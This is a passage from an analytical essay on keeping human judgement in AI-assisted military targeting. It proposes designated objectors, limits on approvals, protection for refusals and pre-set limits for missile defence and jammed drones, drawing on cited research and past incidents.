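The display is easy to add, but the records behind it may be harder to prepare, because old databases often lack a date for each entry. Existing dates can also be misleading. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a street name, the record may show yesterday's date although nobody has looked at the building for ten years. The relevant date is when someone last observed what the building was used for. Automatic warnings, such as those added to Maven after Minab, can't make up for the lack of such an observation.

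### Someone who argues against the strike

On a busy staff, everyone may assume that someone else has looked for reasons not to attack. An army can avoid this by giving one named person that job for each target. The US Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster found that people can learn to look for evidence that conflicts with a first impression. It's harder to do this with one's own ideas. In medicine, teaching people to question themselves has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals with such training made fewer diagnostic errors in one randomised trial, but similar training didn't reduce errors among medical students in another study.

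None of these studies tested a person whose whole job was to disagree, so the case for having one rests mostly on common sense. If she spends half an hour on each target, she can cover about fourteen in an eight-hour shift with breaks.

The job could easily become a formality. A junior captain who has to object to every strike will soon bore the colonel, and her one serious objection may sound like the rest. If she works from the same file as everyone else, she may find nothing wrong with it, as happened with the many reviewers at Minab. She would be more useful if she did her own research into who lives and works near the building, as a civilian harm team does. She also needs the authority to delay a strike while someone answers her objection.

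### Limits on approvals

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an *inherent* shortage of time, caused by the situation, from an *induced* one, caused by the army's own demands. Their example of an induced shortage is the Israeli targeting division. Its staff told +972 Magazine that automation had increased output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. According to Ringquist and Thompson's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), the US military also set a goal in 2025 of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

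A limit on approvals deals with the induced shortage directly. An army could time a proper check and set the limit accordingly. If the check takes twenty minutes, the limit would be three targets an hour for each person. There is also an argument for a limit on the whole shift. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes judgement as a resource that fatigue, overload and strong emotion use up, and that runs out faster in a novice than in a veteran. The argument is philosophical, and the paper doesn't measure how fast judgement runs out.

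The obvious drawback is the number of staff needed. At twenty minutes each, 150 targets a day take 50 hours, or about seven people working seven hours each. An army that can't find those people has to strike fewer targets.

Staff could also easily evade a limit by submitting a compound of ten buildings as one target, so the limit should count buildings or people instead of files. A limit of three an hour could become a quota that everyone feels obliged to fill. Commanders will want to suspend the limit in an emergency, which is reasonable if troops are under attack, but they shouldn't be able to do so merely because the target list is long.

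### Permission to refuse

An approver who rejects the software's advice takes a personal risk. If the rejected target turns out to be a launcher that kills forty people, everyone will know she made the decision, whereas she can blame the software if she approves a bad recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues think this discourages people from overriding the system, and it would do so even if they knew the software was unreliable.

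An army can make approvers less likely to pass targets just because approving is safer for them than refusing. It can promise not to punish honest refusals, avoid rating approvers on how many targets they pass, and review a random sample of approvals as carefully as it reviews refusals. However, some approvers will then reject sound targets because refusing has become easy.

A promise that officers can refuse targets without penalty means little if those who often refuse are never promoted. A commander could also take a rejected target to one approver after another until one agrees. To prevent this, the refusal and its reasons should stay in the target's file, and anyone who overrules it should have to explain why.

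### Practice and practical wisdom

Approvers and analysts who sometimes work without the software keep the skills they need to question it. They also find out how their judgement compares with the software's, which is hard to learn if they always see its answer. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, recommend that officers practise staff work both with and without AI, and that training with AI also teach them not to over-rely on it. They point out that officers may also lose access to AI in war.

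A unit that worked without the software for one shift in ten would be slower during that shift, so the practice probably belongs in exercises and quiet periods. Trainers should also score the unit's work against what investigators established on the ground. If they score it against the software's labels instead, they will teach people the software's mistakes.

Ringquist and Thompson's larger aim is to develop practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. This is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and judge what to do about it. They fear moral deskilling, in which officers who always accept the machine's answer lose this ability, even if the answers are good.

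Wood and Rebera make a similar case with the example of targeting software that correctly identifies enemy soldiers as lawful targets while they are bathing in a river. A person may notice this and wonder whether to kill them, although no rule requires her to. Wood and Rebera also think that people can get to know an opaque system by working with it, as a handler gets to know a dog, and learn to tell when it is near its limits.

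The comparison with a dog seems optimistic for targeting software, because the handler sees what the dog does next, while the officer may never learn what was in the building. She could become familiar with the software in exercises where the trainers know the correct answers, but only if the exercises resemble the war.

Wood and Rebera also offer a rule for when to delegate work. A commander should normally not use an opaque system, and should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of the capacity for judgement before making the most important decisions. To avoid losing skills, she should aim to end the day with almost none of that capacity left, since any left over means she delegated too early.

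This part of the proposal seems mistaken, because a commander who ends every day exhausted has no energy left if the enemy attacks that night. The rule also relies on her noticing when her judgement is failing, and tired people can be bad at that. The sonar operators who stayed awake all night became more confident in their false alarms. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by saying that superiors should take decisions away from people who aren't fit to make them. But the superior may be tired too, and a fixed limit on hours doesn't depend on anyone noticing that their own judgement is failing.

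Practical wisdom is probably most useful for questions the other measures don't settle, such as whether an objection is serious enough to stop a strike. Neither paper tests whether teaching it reduces wrongful deaths.

### Days, minutes and seconds

The number of these measures an approver can use depends mainly on how much time she has. The table gives one possible version of each measure for three kinds of decision.

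| Measure | Planned strike, with days | Moving target, with minutes | Missile defence, with seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | New images, analysts, local records | A call to a nearby unit, a second camera | Independent tests and air traffic data, before the watch |
| Deciding first | Written assessment by someone who hasn't seen the label | A look at the video before the label appears | Not possible for each missile |
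| Age and origin of data | Full history of the record | Time of the last clear view | Origin of the data behind the settings |
| Arguing against | Hours of separate research | One colleague asks what else it could be | A challenge to the settings beforehand |
| Limit on approvals | Strict | Exceptions for attacks in progress | A maximum number of shots before the system stops |
| Practice without the software | Full staff exercises | Timed exercises | Rehearsal of switching to manual control |
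| Refusal | Strike waits | Crew keeps following the vehicle | Officer declines to switch on automatic fire |

For a planned strike on the building, the army could use every measure. An analyst who hasn't seen the label studies recent images, a second person looks for civilians nearby, and the approver gets both results before she sees the score. Someone checks again just before the strike, in case a family has moved in. If this takes four hours of staff time per target, 1,000 targets need 4,000 hours, or 50 people working ten-hour days for eight days. An army that chooses when to start a war can do most of this work beforehand.

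Suppose instead that software labels a moving lorry as a missile launcher. The lorry will reach a forest in six minutes, and nobody can send a patrol to check. The officer can still watch the video for thirty seconds without the label, ask a colleague what else the lorry could be, and call a unit that may have seen it. She also needs to know whether a drone can follow the lorry beyond the forest, because that would give her more than six minutes to decide.

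Commanders can help by deciding in advance what would be enough to justify a strike. They might require a clear view of the launcher itself and a road free of other traffic. If the officer can't confirm both in time, she lets the lorry go. The rule might let her act with less certainty if the crew is visibly preparing to fire, because then waiting could kill people too.

Missile defence can leave no time for independent judgement. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship's radar detects it 40 kilometres away, it arrives in about 24 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. Requiring a person to notice an alert, understand it and press a button adds delay and almost no judgement.

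Human judgement can still determine what the system does, but only in advance. Wood and Rebera suggest that a commander might hand over the whole targeting cycle for a narrow class of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones, with limits of place and time. She would have to settle three things:

- where the system may fire, for instance within 30 kilometres of the ship and outside civilian air corridors
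- when it may fire, for instance for two hours, after which it stops unless she renews the permission
- what it may fire at, for instance only objects that are heading for the ship at more than twice the speed of sound.

The last setting would have protected Iran Air Flight 655, since no airliner now in service flies nearly that fast. It would also have let through a slower missile, but slower threats usually leave a person more time to look at them. An object flying at 250 metres a second takes 160 seconds to cover the same 40 kilometres. Missiles that fly just above the waves are an exception, because the ship may not detect them until they are much closer.

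The settings need the same checks as a planned strike because the system will rapidly repeat any error in them. Once the system is running, the officer on watch can switch it off if she learns that a friendly aircraft is in the area, but she doesn't judge each shot.

Nuclear warning also leaves little time for judgement, but settings made in advance are no solution there, because a mistaken nuclear response could kill millions, while a mistaken interceptor may destroy one aircraft. A missile may take less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some people hope that AI will detect launches sooner and so give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to spend the extra time checking the AI's warning. If it came three minutes earlier but took five minutes longer to check, they would have two minutes less to decide. This argument holds only if an AI's warning takes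 longer to check than an ordinary one, which is plausible if nobody can explain how the AI reached it.

### If the enemy removes the person

Critics of these measures can argue that an army that requires human approval of targets will lose soldiers, and perhaps the war, to one that doesn't. In their view, an enemy that lets machines approve their own targets will strike first. It can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes a weapon that needs human approval useless.

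The argument from speed is weak for planned strikes, because removing the approver saves a few minutes from a process that takes days. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones that it had hidden in lorries near several airfields and launched remotely. Ukraine said that it had planned the operation for about a year and a half, and that drones which lost their signal used AI to continue along routes people had planned. The drones therefore didn't need to choose targets themselves if they were jammed, because people had chosen the targets long before.

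The objection is much stronger for moving targets. Jamming is common at the front in Ukraine, and a drone often loses its link in the last few hundred metres before it hits. But an operator can choose a tank while she still has video and let software finish the attack, as the "Last Mile" module is meant to do. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, but jamming doesn't affect it.

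Finishing an attack also carries some risk. If the tank passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side, the software might follow the tractor when nobody can stop it. A short time limit on the lock would reduce this risk.

Neither solution works for a drone that has to search for targets after it has lost contact. A commander must either not use it or restrict it in advance, as in missile defence. She might allow it to attack only armoured vehicles on a stretch of front where recent evidence shows that no civilians remain. This is hard because some people stay in frontline villages for years, and an armoured ambulance can look much like a troop carrier. In a town, she should probably accept that jamming has stopped the attack.

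An army that follows these rules will lose some targets that a less careful enemy would have hit. A gun crew can drive away while an operator spends thirty seconds looking at a video. But careless automation also wastes weapons on decoys and may kill the army's own troops, who often use the same types of vehicle as the enemy. Nobody knows how these disadvantages compare, so it would be overconfident to claim that careful approval always brings a net military benefit.

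The critics are right that nobody can approve each shot against the fastest missiles, but much of Ukraine's air defence is against slower targets. Many of the drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities are propeller-driven and fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so they take at least half an hour to reach a city 100 kilometres from the border. Crews can use that time to work out what they are. When hundreds arrive together, there may be too many for people to judge one by one, and automatic fire becomes more attractive. Automatic fire is also less dangerous in Ukraine than in most places. The country closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so the main risk is to its own aircraft, whereas the same settings could bring down an airliner over the Persian Gulf.
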